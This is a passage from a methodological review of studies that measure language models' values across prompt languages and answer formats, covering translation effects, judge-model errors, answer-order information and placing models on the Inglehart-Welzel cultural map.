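The chat model GLM 4 always began its reply with a line break, so the answer letters "A" and "B" together had a probability of about 0.00000003. Yi 1.5 often began with an opening bracket. When the researchers supplied these first characters, the letters received nearly all the probability. Yi's uncorrected scores suggested that post-training had made the model more favourable to China, but the corrected scores showed the opposite.

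Such habits can also depend on the language. For Mistral, the two letters had a combined probability of 0.09 in English, 0.60 in French and 0.58 in Chinese, so the English score covers a much smaller share of what the model might have written. Mistral's answers were much more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, but this difference in coverage makes the size of the shift hard to trust. Testers who use letter probabilities should report the letters' combined probability in each language and compare a sample of scores with complete replies.

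### Preferences that remain after reasoning

Bladon and Bent's results are also a partial counterexample to the claim that forced preferences disappear in a freer format. They asked seven chat models to explain their reasoning in one or two sentences and then answer "(A)" or "(B)". Six of the seven kept the direction of their preference for or against China.

The table shows the scores in log-odds, where 0 is neutral, 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and negative scores are in the other country's favour. The last column is based only on the letters the models wrote, and ranges from −1 if they never chose China to 1 if they always did.

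| Model | Letter at once | Letter after reasoning | Written letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.77 | −3.27 | −0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.96 | −0.52 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 8B | −1.01 | −4.65 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.91 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 0.17 | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −0.72 | −0.38 | −0.02 |
| GLM 4 9B | −0.10 | −2.47 | −0.05 |

The preferences changed far more in size than in sign. Qwen's lost most of its strength, while Gemma's and GLM's grew several times larger. The written letters are even weaker evidence. Each model gave 60 replies, so chance alone would typically move the last column by about 0.13, and only Mistral and Gemma show a clear lean. Qwen had the strongest preference for China when it answered immediately, but it chose China in only about half of its written answers. The researchers attribute this to position-based choices that cancel out.

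The models still had to end with a letter, and none could answer that both countries were equally at fault. The experiment therefore shows that some preferences remain after brief reasoning, but not that they would appear in free text.

### Questionnaires and everyday replies

Two studies compare models' questionnaire scores with their responses to realistic situations. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models two versions of a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. They also gave the models 104 real requests, including questions to chatbots and letters to an advice column, and measured the probability each model assigned to five possible replies per request. Earlier human ratings had linked many of these replies to particular values, and a model scored higher on a value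 if it assigned a higher probability to the replies linked to it.

The two questionnaires gave similar rankings of a model's values, with an average correlation of 0.74, but their correlation with the replies was only about 0.3. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they found similar to their own thinking, so the low correlation isn't simply because the replies measure something unrelated. However, the models didn't write these replies. Song and colleagues chose fixed replies because they consider labelling free text too unreliable.

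*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 setups of open models on 5,144 situations. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in both orders, and wrote their own free-text answers. They also completed a 40-item values questionnaire. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, chose a different response in every direct comparison, and then wrote about legal options and safety.

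The questionnaire and the free answers had a correlation of just 0.037, based on 14 setups. Much of this low correlation may come from a difference in subject matter, because the questionnaire describes people in general terms while the free answers deal with specific situations. When the ratings and the free answers concerned the same situations, the median correlation was 0.43. Choices and free answers had a correlation of 0.50, and ratings and choices 0.73. A moderate gap between the formats therefore remains.

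When models later chose between their own free-text answer and a ready-made one, they favoured their own in all 17 setups with enough usable data. This makes it less likely that the free-text answers were random products of the format, although the models may have recognised their own style.

### Errors of the judge model

Researchers usually have a judge model classify free text. Chetvergov and colleagues compared five automatic methods on the same free answers. One found no values in 47% of them, while the other four each found at least one value in over 96%. Human annotators agreed only moderately on which values were present (a kappa of 0.415 on 200 answers, each annotated three times), so part of the difficulty lies in the task. Deciding whether a text agrees with a statement is easier, and Röttger and colleagues' judge model matched human labels in 99–100% of cases.

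A judge that makes more mistakes in one language can create a gap between languages. Suppose 60% of a model's texts support a proposal in both English and Bengali, and the rest oppose it. In English, the judge correctly classifies 95% of the supporting texts and 95% of the opposing ones, so it reports 59% support (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05). In Bengali, it also classifies 95% of the opposing texts correctly, but only 80% of the supporting ones, because it misses polite or indirect support. It therefore reports 50% support, and the 9-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

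If s is the share of supporting texts that the judge classifies correctly and t the share of opposing ones, the tester can correct the result:

true share = (reported share + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

For Bengali this gives (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 60%. The correction needs s and t for each language, which published checks seldom provide. Kabir and colleagues reviewed 200 free answers by hand and found the judge 95.7% accurate, but they pooled the languages, so its accuracy in Bengali could be much lower.

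Native speakers should therefore label a separate sample in each language without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample needs enough texts that support a statement and enough that oppose it. If 79% of the texts oppose it, as in the sample that Röttger and colleagues labelled, a judge that always reports opposition is right 79% of the time. The sample also can't be very small, because a judge that labels 95 of 100 texts correctly could still have a true accuracy anywhere from 89% to 98%.

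### Using two formats in both languages

A tester should choose the main format to suit the claim. Comparing a model with survey respondents requires the survey's original answer options, while a claim about the advice people get from a chatbot should be tested with ordinary requests. Experiments on open-ended political texts in 16 languages show that free-text tests are feasible on a large scale.

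Testing both languages in a second answer format shows whether a gap between them depends on the format. *QSTN*, a Python tool, can run the same questionnaire with different presentations and response methods. The difference between the two gaps shows how much the format matters. If a model scores 0.5 points higher in German with forced answers and 0.4 points higher with free ones, the formats give similar results. If the gap with free answers is instead −0.4, as could happen with the German persona in *Break the Checkbox*, the tester has found an effect of the format and can't yet report a general effect of language.

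## Which differences between prompt languages survive

A published difference between prompt languages is convincing to the extent that the researchers ruled out other causes: translation, answer order, wording and answer format. No study discussed here varies all four at once, but several control some of them well.

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, gave open models official human translations of survey questions, with the answer options in every possible order. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had models write political texts instead of choosing from answer options. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the language of a moral dilemma from the language in which a model reasons about it. The table adds the English–Russian benchmark by Didenko and colleagues and three studies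 from earlier sections.

| Study | Models | Languages | Translation | Answer order | Wording | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labat and colleagues | 7 | 8 European | Official, one version | All 120 orders | One | Most probable letter or number | Clear effects on some items, near agreement on others |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | 11 | 16 | Machine, one version | No answer list | Synonyms and several sentence frames | Free text | Language explains more than model, but differently for each topic |
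| Didenko and colleagues | 11 | English, Russian | One version | Fixed | One | Choice between two actions | Small shifts, model ranking mostly kept |
| Li and colleagues | 9 | English, Chinese | Machine, partly repeated with a second system | Fixed | One | Verdict after reasoning | Instructed reasoning language shifts verdict rates more than input language |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | 5 | English, Spanish, French | Official, then machine | Fixed | Second wording in each language | Number from 0 to 3 | Most robust shifts remain |
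| Huang, Lu and Cai | 8 | 6 | Question templates written separately in each language | Balanced for letters | Opposite terms, several forms | Sentences, yes/no and letters | Models stay recognisable across languages |
| Won and colleagues | 8 | Korean, English | One version | Both orders | One | One letter | Choices shift by about 20 points per dilemma |

The most common weakness is the translation. Only Levy Yeyati and Li and their colleagues replaced it and ran the comparison again.

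### Effects confined to certain questions

Labat and colleagues took 24 questions from the European Values Study, whose national teams had already used them in interviews. Each question had five answers, usually running from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" with a neutral midpoint. They asked each question in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. In each language, they used all 120 answer orders, labeled the answers with letters or numbers, and ended the prompt with nothing, a space or a new line. This made 8 × 120 × 2 × 3, or 5,760, prompts per question. They counted the most probable label as the model's answer.

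The researchers first gave ten of the questions to more than thirty models. Seven models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, gave their most common answer to at least 40% of the prompts on average, twice the rate expected from random answers. Only these seven received the other 14 questions. This selection may hide some language effects, because a model that changes its answer with the language gives its most common answer less often.

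On several questions the seven models hardly differed between languages. Labat and colleagues merged the five answer options into agree, neutral and disagree, and recorded each model's most common answer in each language, which gives 56 results per question. In all 56, the models rejected a statement favouring men over women in employment. In 55, they agreed that same-sex couples are equally good parents, and in 55 they supported taxes to prevent environmental pollution. A habit of agreeing can't explain this pattern, because the models rejected the first statement.

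Questions about work and family duty divided the models more. On whether people need a job to develop their talents, 31 of the 56 results were "agree", 16 neutral and 9 "disagree". Qwen 2.5 72B's results were "agree" in three languages, neutral in four and "disagree" in one. Answers about putting work before leisure, caring for sick parents and having children as a duty to society also varied greatly by language.

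Even on these questions, changing the language doesn't always reverse the answer. Llama 3.1 70B mostly agreed in all eight languages that children have a duty to care for sick parents, and only the rate of agreement varied. Llama rejected a duty to have children in six languages, and Qwen 2.5 72B rejected it in seven.

Labat and colleagues suggest that safety training gives models a fixed position on discrimination in every language but doesn't affect their answers about work ethic and family obligations. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. Translation could also explain part of the pattern. A slightly stronger word for "duty" can change the answer of a model that is nearly undecided, but it won't make a model endorse discrimination that it firmly rejects. The items with the largest language effects are therefore also the ones where a translation flaw would distort the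 answers most, and the study used only one version in each language.

Because the study averaged over every order, a simple order effect can't explain these differences, but a stronger tendency to agree in some languages might. The study also relied on label probabilities, which can differ from what a model writes. All seven models date from 2024, so current models may answer differently.

### Comparing language with answer order

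To measure how much the language matters, Labat and colleagues used mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about a model's answer R is its entropy,

H(R) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r)

where p(r) is the share of prompts that produce answer r. The entropy is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two. The mutual information between the answer and the language L is

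I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L)

where H(R | L) is the average entropy within a single language.

Suppose a model is prompted in eight languages, and it agrees with a statement in half of all prompts and disagrees in the rest. If it always agrees in four languages and never agrees in the other four, the language determines the answer, and the mutual information between language and answer is 1 bit. If it agrees half the time in every language, the mutual information is 0. If it agrees 75% of the time in four languages and 25% in the other four, it is 0.19 bits, about the average for Llama 3.1 70B.

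The table gives the averages over all 24 questions, using the three merged answers.

| Model | Language, bits | Order, bits | Language, normalised | Order, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.187 | 0.211 | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.276 | 0.238 | 0.120 | 0.057 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.199 | 0.227 | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.238 | 0.258 | 0.098 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.353 | 0.260 | 0.146 | 0.060 |
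| Mistral Nemo | 0.214 | 0.209 | 0.088 | 0.048 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.258 | 0.261 | 0.104 | 0.059 |

On the raw figures, order is ahead of language in four of the seven models. After normalisation, language is ahead in all seven. The researchers normalise because a factor with many values can seem informative by chance. Each language covers 720 prompts per question, but each order covers only 48, and small groups differ more from one another even if order has no effect. Their formula is

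normalised information = 2 · I(R; X) / (H(R) + H(X))

where X is the language or the order. Eight equally common languages have an entropy of 3 bits, and 120 equally common orders have 6.9. The formula therefore divides the figure for order by a much larger number, however strongly order affects the answers.

Even if order had no effect, chance alone would produce a roughly estimated 0.03 bits, assuming 48 independent answers per order and three answers in regular use. Order's lead over language in the four models ranges from 0.003 to 0.028 bits, so the raw figures don't show that order matters more. The normalised figures don't show that language clearly matters more either, because much of its advantage comes from the divisor. Language and order seem to have had effects of similar size, while label type and prompt ending seem to have had very little effect.

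Combinations of factors also affect the results. For Llama 3.1 70B, the total uncertainty averages 0.84 bits, and the separate contributions of language, order, label type and prompt ending add up to 0.44. Since this readout involves no randomness, the other 0.40 bits must come from combinations, such as an answer order that changes the result only in Czech. The language gap a tester finds with one answer order could therefore differ from the gap with another.

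### Political texts without answer options

Amayuelas and colleagues did not give the models a list of answers, so responses could not be directly biased towards an answer's place in the list or its letter. They tested 11 models from nine developers in 16 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Thai, on 14 topics. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten texts in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request, which produced about 74,000 texts in total.

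The researchers used three embedding models to convert the texts into lists of numbers. In each cell, they trained a simple classifier to separate the favourable texts from the opposing ones, then used it to place the neutral texts between the two. The cell's neutral point is the average position of its neutral texts. It shows whether supposedly neutral articles about immigration, for example, are more like the model's case for immigration or its case against it.

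They then split the variation in the neutral texts' positions by source. The third column follows from the published shares.

| Source | Share of systematic variation | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 62% | 7.4% |
| Topic alone | 26% | 3.1% |
| All terms involving the model | 12% | 1.4% |
| Differences between texts in the same cell | Not included | 88% |

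Language explains about five times as much of the variation as the choice of model does, but both effects are small compared with the differences between texts in the same cell. Those texts came from ten prompts that differed in aspect of the topic, sentence frame and choice of synonyms. Setting the temperature to zero didn't change these proportions, so random sampling didn't cause the differences within cells.

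Ten texts are too few to establish how one model treats one topic in one language. Averaging them reduces the within-cell part from 88% to about 8.8 on the same scale, which is still more than the 7.4 due to language. The pattern over languages and topics is much more reliable when averaged over all 11 models. Two halves of the data then give patterns that correlate at 0.93, compared with 0.40 for individual cells.

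Amayuelas and colleagues also found that the models shared most of the pattern. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh model's pattern with a correlation of 0.61, well above chance. Shared training text could produce this agreement, but so could a shared translation error, because every model received the same prompts, which Claude Opus 4.7 had translated once from English. A second model judged 88.9% of the 1,770 translated phrases fully equivalent to the originals, but this check didn't measure how the other phrases, or small differences in connotation, affected the texts.

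To estimate the effect of wording, the researchers compared texts whose prompts used different neutral expressions, such as "about", "regarding" and "on the topic of". After a correction for chance, the neutral point moved by 0.163 units when the expression changed, 0.284 when the language changed and 0.085 when the model changed. Variance is proportional to the square of these shifts, so changing the language produced about three times as much variance as changing the expression.

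The synonym result makes it less likely that one badly chosen synonym caused the whole language effect. It doesn't set an upper limit on the effect of translation, because a new translation would also replace the name of the topic, the phrase describing the position and the sentence around them, and those changes could add up. Changing the wording within a language also moved this measure about half as much as changing the language did, which is a high noise floor.

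If a model writes a more extreme favourable text in Thai than in English, the neutral text's position between the two sides can shift even though the neutral text itself hasn't changed. Three human raters, who together covered four of the languages, agreed only moderately with the classifier on individual texts (correlations of 0.31 to 0.37), but their averages for each topic matched it better (0.51 to 0.77). The measure is therefore more useful for finding broad patterns than for judging a model's view of a single topic in Thai.

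The two studies' findings on gender differ, but they can both be right. Labat and colleagues found complete agreement on job discrimination, while Amayuelas and colleagues found that gender was one of the two topics where language had the largest effect, explaining 11.2% of the variation. A model can reject discrimination in every language and still emphasize different arguments in each one when it writes a neutral article about gender policy.

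### Small shifts and the unit of analysis

Didenko and colleagues measured two value dimensions, using 112 short scenarios for each. The first runs from obedient to emancipative choices, and the second from sacred to secular ones. Emancipative choices favour autonomy, equality and having a say. A model's score on each dimension is the share of its choices on the emancipative or secular side.

Switching from English to Russian changed the scores of the 11 models by an average of 2.9 percentage points on the emancipative dimension and 3.6 on the secular dimension, ignoring direction. The largest change was 7.1 points, for DeepSeek V3.2. The models differed from each other much more, with English scores ranging from 55% to 84% across the full panel of twenty. The ranking of the 11 models therefore changed little, and the correlation between the two languages was 0.90 on the emancipative dimension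 and 0.79 on the secular one.

Whether these shifts are statistically significant depends on what counts as an independent observation. The two dimensions and 11 models give 22 comparisons. With each scenario as one observation, two comparisons were significant before correction for multiple tests and none were afterwards. With each reply as one observation, about 3,200 per comparison in each language, 11 of the 22 remained significant after correction.

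Randomly splitting the replies within one language produced differences of at most 0.13 points, so the shifts are real for these scenarios in this translation. There is only weak evidence that they would appear with new scenarios.

However, the benchmark is too small to rule out a general shift. Didenko and colleagues cite a power calculation in which reliably detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,000 items, roughly nine times as many as each dimension had. Ten of the 11 models moved towards the emancipative side in Russian, which looks more systematic than the separate tests suggest. But all the models read the same translation, so a few words with a different tone could have moved them in the same direction.

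The fixed answer order could also have produced the shift, because the emancipative or secular option nearly always came second. A preference for the second option would need to be only about 3.5 points stronger in Russian to produce it. The stable ranking is better supported than the shift, since a bias that affects all models equally does not change their order.

Results from political questionnaires also look contradictory. According to a summary by Amayuelas and colleagues, Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025) gave models the Political Compass in the official languages of the 50 most populous countries, and Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) gave it in 14 languages with 11 paraphrases of each statement. Both found that the language shifts a model's measured position, but Weeber and colleagues (2026) found few differences between five European languages.

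The range of languages tested may explain part of this disagreement. Training text is probably more similar across five European languages than across the official languages of 50 countries. Helwe and colleagues also used machine translation, which tends to be less reliable for languages with little available text. But distance between languages can't fully explain the disagreement, because Levy Yeyati and colleagues found shifts between English, Spanish and French that mostly remained after retranslation.

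Whether a difference survives also depends on whether researchers test shifts individually or in total. Many small shifts in the same direction can change the total even if none is significant on its own, while a few large shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. Gurgurov and colleagues used 11 paraphrases, which makes it less likely that one odd wording caused their result, but paraphrasing doesn't remove a model's tendency to agree more readily in one language.

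### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

A model that receives a dilemma in Chinese usually also reasons in Chinese, so an ordinary comparison with English changes both the prompt language and the reasoning language. Li and colleagues varied the two separately. They used 847 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection. Each of nine models judged every story in both languages, and for each version it was instructed to reason once in English and once in Chinese. The score was the share of stories in which the model found the narrator at fault.

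The clearest example is Ernie 4.5, a Chinese model. How often it blamed the narrator depended much more on the language it was told to reason in than on the language of the story. On the English Reddit stories, it blamed the narrator in 55% of cases when told to reason in English and in 34% when told to reason in Chinese. On the Chinese versions of the same stories, the figures were 57% and 31%.

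The researchers report that, across the nine models, changing the reasoning language moved the share by an average of 7.2 points on the Reddit stories, while changing the story language moved it by 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the averages were 6.9 and 3.3 points. The published verdict rates give different averages for the Reddit stories, about 11.3 and 7.2 points. The reasoning language has the larger effect in both calculations, but it is uncertain whether that effect is twice as large.

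Translation is unlikely to explain the effect of the reasoning instruction, because that comparison keeps the story's text the same. It could more easily explain the effect of the story's language, because Li and colleagues had language models translate the stories in a colloquial style and adapt cultural references. In one Reddit story, a sister-in-law who "lives at home" in the original still "lies flat" at home in the Chinese version. "Lying flat" is Chinese slang for giving up on effort, so a reader of that version has more reason to disapprove of her, whatever language the reader thinks in.

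The researchers therefore repeated the Reddit experiment with Google Translate. For the eight models with complete data, the average effects were 7.8 points for the reasoning language and 3.4 for the story language, close to the original result. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one translation system.

The overall gap between the two languages was less stable. With the original translations, the models blamed the narrator 5.6 points less often when both story and reasoning were in Chinese than when both were in English. With Google's translations, the gap was 2.6 points, less than half as large, though Li and colleagues describe the two results as close. The 95% interval for the change runs from almost zero to 7.4 points, so the choice of translation may have produced hardly any of the original gap or all of it.

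The average also hides large differences between models. In the repeated experiment, the reasoning language had a much larger effect than the story language for Ernie, DeepSeek and Nemotron. The two effects were about the same for four other models, and the story language had a slightly larger effect for Claude Sonnet 4. Without Ernie, the ratio falls from 2.3 to about 1.7.

Counts of reversed verdicts show a different pattern from the overall share, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the share. On the Reddit stories, changing the story language reversed about 18% of the nine models' verdicts, and so did changing the reasoning language. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story language reversed 16% of verdicts and changing the reasoning language reversed 13%. Reasoning in Chinese mostly made the models more lenient, while translating the story made some verdicts harsher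 and others milder. Scattered changes of meaning in translation would produce that mixture. The experiment had no reworded stories within one language, so it doesn't show how many verdicts rewording alone would have reversed.

It is also unclear whether the reasoning language itself caused the leniency, because the instruction both set the language and gave the model the role of a native speaker. On the Chinese versions of the Chinese dilemmas, Ernie never followed the instruction to reason in English, yet it blamed the narrator in 44% of cases with that instruction and in 32% with the instruction to reason in Chinese. The instruction therefore changed Ernie's verdicts without changing the language it reasoned in.

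In a small follow-up with 30 stories, the researchers asked three models to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. This reduced the number of changed verdicts by only 12% to 33%, so the role probably isn't the whole explanation. Among the six models that nearly always followed the language instruction, the reasoning language still had a larger effect than the story language (5.2 points versus 3.5). The reasoning language therefore seems likely to have some effect, but it is smaller than the headline figure.

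In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open models moral tests with answer keys in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One dataset used judgments collected from people in each language. The models' agreement with those people was 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers conclude that translation can't be the main reason for the gap, because this dataset wasn't translated from a common source.

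The dataset removes translation errors but doesn't isolate a difference in values. A model may score low in Hindi because it understands Hindi less well, because the Hindi dilemmas are harder or because the human judges agreed less. The native data are still a useful check. In machine-translated stories, words related to care predicted a favourable verdict in four of the six languages. The corresponding test on the native dataset used people's own moral values and showed no significant link with care in any language. Farid and colleagues also found that one model's explanations used similar ethical arguments in most of the languages, so different verdicts needn't come from different moral principles.

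### Why language outweighs the model in some studies

Amayuelas and colleagues found that language matters more than the model, while Didenko and colleagues and Huang, Lu and Cai found the reverse. Part of the conflict comes from whether a study averages over topics. The next table shows invented scores for two models on two topics.

| | Topic X | Topic Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, English | 60 | 40 | 50 |
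| Model 1, Thai | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model 2, English | 65 | 45 | 55 |
| Model 2, Thai | 45 | 65 | 55 |

On each topic, changing the language moves the score by 20 points and changing the model moves it by 5. When the scores are averaged across topics, the language differences cancel out, but the models still differ by 5. A researcher who reports results by topic will therefore conclude that language matters more than the model, and one who reports only the average will conclude the opposite.

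The data on political texts follow this pattern. Effects involving language account for 7.4% of the variation. Of this, 6.4 percentage points come from effects that differ by topic, and 1.0 comes from a general lean in one language across topics. All terms involving the model account for 1.4% in total. Language therefore explains much more variation than the model when topic-specific effects are included, but the general lean is no larger than the differences between models. The benchmark by Didenko and colleagues averages over seven themes, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in its scores.

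When a study uses a single translation for each language, translation errors also inflate the measured effect of language. If an Arabic phrase is too strong, it shifts every model's answers, and the analysis counts that shift as an effect of language. Nothing comparable increases the differences between models, so a ratio of language effect to model effect such as five to one is probably too high.

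Researchers can also remove shared effects on purpose, as Huang, Lu and Cai did when they matched each model's profile across languages. That match is compatible with the shared shifts that Amayuelas and colleagues found, because models can keep their differences from one another while the language moves all of them in the same direction.

The shares also depend on which models and languages are tested. Sixteen languages from nine families leave more room for variation than English and Russian alone, and a panel of models whose scores range from 55% to 84% leaves more than a group of very similar chatbots. Adding Swahili or an unusually conservative model changes the shares even if the models already in the panel give the same answers as before.

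The type of question may also matter. Before their English–Russian benchmark, Didenko and colleagues tested six models in five languages with short questions based on Hofstede's dimensions, and found that language often mattered more than the model. They attribute the benchmark's different result to its scenarios, which give the model more context. But they also changed the value framework, the models and the languages, so comparing the two studies can't show which change was responsible. Asking the same models both kinds of question in the same languages would test their explanation directly.

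## Whether a model's answers match a particular country

To show that a model takes on a country's values when it answers in that country's language, a researcher has to check that its answers move towards that country more than towards others. Many comparisons between models and national populations use the Inglehart-Welzel map.

### From ten answers to a point on the map

The map's ten items ask about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petitions, the importance of God, national pride, homosexuality, abortion, the country's most important aims and the qualities children should learn. With z for each answer standardised against the country averages and w for its weight from the principal component analysis, Nguyen and Ahmad calculate the survival to self-expression axis as follows:

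horizontal position = 1.81 × (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀) + 0.38

The vertical axis, from traditional to secular values, uses a second set of weights and the constants 1.61 and −0.01. The constants only stretch and shift the result to fit the published map.

Different answers can produce the same point. If trust and petitions had equal weights, a model one standard deviation above average on trust and one below on petitions would occupy the same point as a model average on both.

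The formula also compares a model's answers with averages over large samples of people. Suppose the country averages for homosexuality have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2. A very tolerant country with an average of 8.5 is two standard deviations above the mean, but a model that always answers 10 is 2.75 above it. In Nguyen and Ahmad's data, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered 10 every time, so an item like this can place a model further from the mean than any country.

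### The original finding

Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models with 107 countries and territories, and all five leaned towards English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-3.5 was nearest to Sweden and GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands. The models' positions were very similar on the self-expression axis but varied more on the secular one, so the evidence for a shared lean is stronger for tolerance and individual freedom than for secularism. Which country is nearest means little, because GPT-4o was almost as close to Andorra (0.21 units) as to Finland.

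The researchers then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in each country. The table shows GPT-4o's distance from the people of four countries and its average distance across all the countries.

| People | Country not named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Average | 2.42 | 1.57 |

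Naming the country brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of the people in 71% of the countries. It imitated Jordanians well even though its default answers were very far from theirs, and imitated Finns badly even though its default answers were close. A model's default answers therefore don't show how well it can represent a country's people on request. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for open-weight models. Automatically optimised prompts improved the average match but still failed for some countries.

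### Twelve models and thirty prompts

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the map test with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They used the 88 countries with data on all ten items. Each model answered under 30 prompts, which paired each of ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person", with each of three tones. The standard tone was neutral, the friendly one invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and the combative one told it to answer directly and decisively.

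To measure random variation, the researchers also ran one prompt ten times with different random seeds. For each model and item, they then calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (seed deviation + prompt deviation) / between-model deviation

The seed deviation is the standard deviation over the ten repeated runs, and the prompt deviation is the same measure over the 30 prompts. The between-model deviation is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the item. On national pride, which has a four-point scale, Qwen2.5 7B had a seed deviation of 0.48 and a prompt deviation of 0.50, and the between-model deviation was 0.70. The ratio is (0.48 + 0.50) / 0.70, or 1.4, so the combined noise is larger than the typical difference between models.

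The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 model-item pairs. Three of the 120 possible pairs had no ratio because of refusals. The table gives each model's position under the standard tone and the number of items with a ratio above 1.

| Model | Self-expression | Secular | Items above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
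| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi 6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not placed | Not placed | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT 7B | Not placed | Not placed | 4 of 9 |

All ten models with a position on the map landed in its self-expression half, including the four from Chinese developers, so the broad Western lean that Tao and colleagues found replicates. The replication is less precise than the models' average position suggests. That average is only 0.39 units from the GPT position in the earlier study, but the individual models are about 2.1 units from the average and range over more than five units on the secular axis.

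Changing the tone alone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, about the distance between GPT-4o and the average country in the earlier study. Missing answers may explain some of this shift, since Mistral gave no usable reply about God or abortion under 12 of the 30 prompts. Qwen2.5 3B moved the least, by at most 0.11 units. On average, both alternative tones moved the models towards self-expression and secular values.

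Qwen2.5 3B gave consistent answers, but they didn't resemble those of any country. None of its items had a ratio above 1, yet it was so far up the secular axis that it lay beyond the edge of the plotted map.

### What the ratio can and cannot show

Nguyen and Ahmad add the two deviations to get a cautious upper limit on the noise. If the two sources are independent, the squares of the deviations add instead, and the ratio for Qwen2.5 7B on national pride becomes √(0.48² + 0.50²) / 0.70, or 0.99, just below the threshold. Applying this rule to the full published table reduces the number of pairs with a ratio above 1 from 49 to about 37, or 32%. Even this rule may overstate the noise for the commercial GPT models, because they answered the 30 prompts at their default temperature and their prompt deviation therefore already includes some random variation.

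The ratio also rises when the models agree. Suppose all the models answer an item almost identically, with a between-model deviation of 0.1, and each has a total noise of 0.2. The ratio is then 2. But if country averages on that item have a standard deviation of 0.8, the noise is too small to move a model's answer from one end of the human range to the other. The ratio as defined mainly shows whether a single answer can distinguish one model from the rest. For a claim that models resemble Finns more than Jordanians, the spread between countries is a better denominator.

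Averaging a map position over ten prompts reduces an independent prompt deviation of 0.50 to about 0.16, but it doesn't remove the effect of a tone. The 2.41-unit shift is therefore a more serious problem for map positions than the 42% of pairs above the threshold.

A model can also have a low ratio and still give unstable answers. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of only 0.57, partly because the models differed widely. But its answer to the first prompt differed from its answers to 25 of the other 29 prompts, so a researcher who used only the first would have recorded an answer that was unusual for the model.

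### Two models that could not be placed

Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer about homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT 7B, a model adapted to Arabic, gave none about national pride. Placing a model on the map requires all ten answers, so neither model can be placed. Dropping such models skews the map toward models that answer questions about sex and religion.

To illustrate, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in a neutral answer for AceGPT's missing item. This put the model near East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby. They don't treat this position as valid. The result is also weak evidence about whether Arabic training brings a model closer to Arab values, because every prompt was in English.

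Rewording a question to avoid refusals can distort the results. When the researchers asked about "the role of God" instead of using the official wording, "How important is God in your life?", the item's median ratio was 1.45. Restoring the official wording lowered it to 0.95, but AceGPT answered less often.

### Prompt language or naming the country

Bulté and Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, tested whether models' answers move closer to those of a country's people when the prompt is in their language. They asked ten models 24 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and 39 from the World Values Survey. They asked these in 11 languages and paired each language with one country. They used official translations where these existed, and native speakers corrected the machine-translated parts. They asked each question 12 times per condition, varying the temperature and system prompt.

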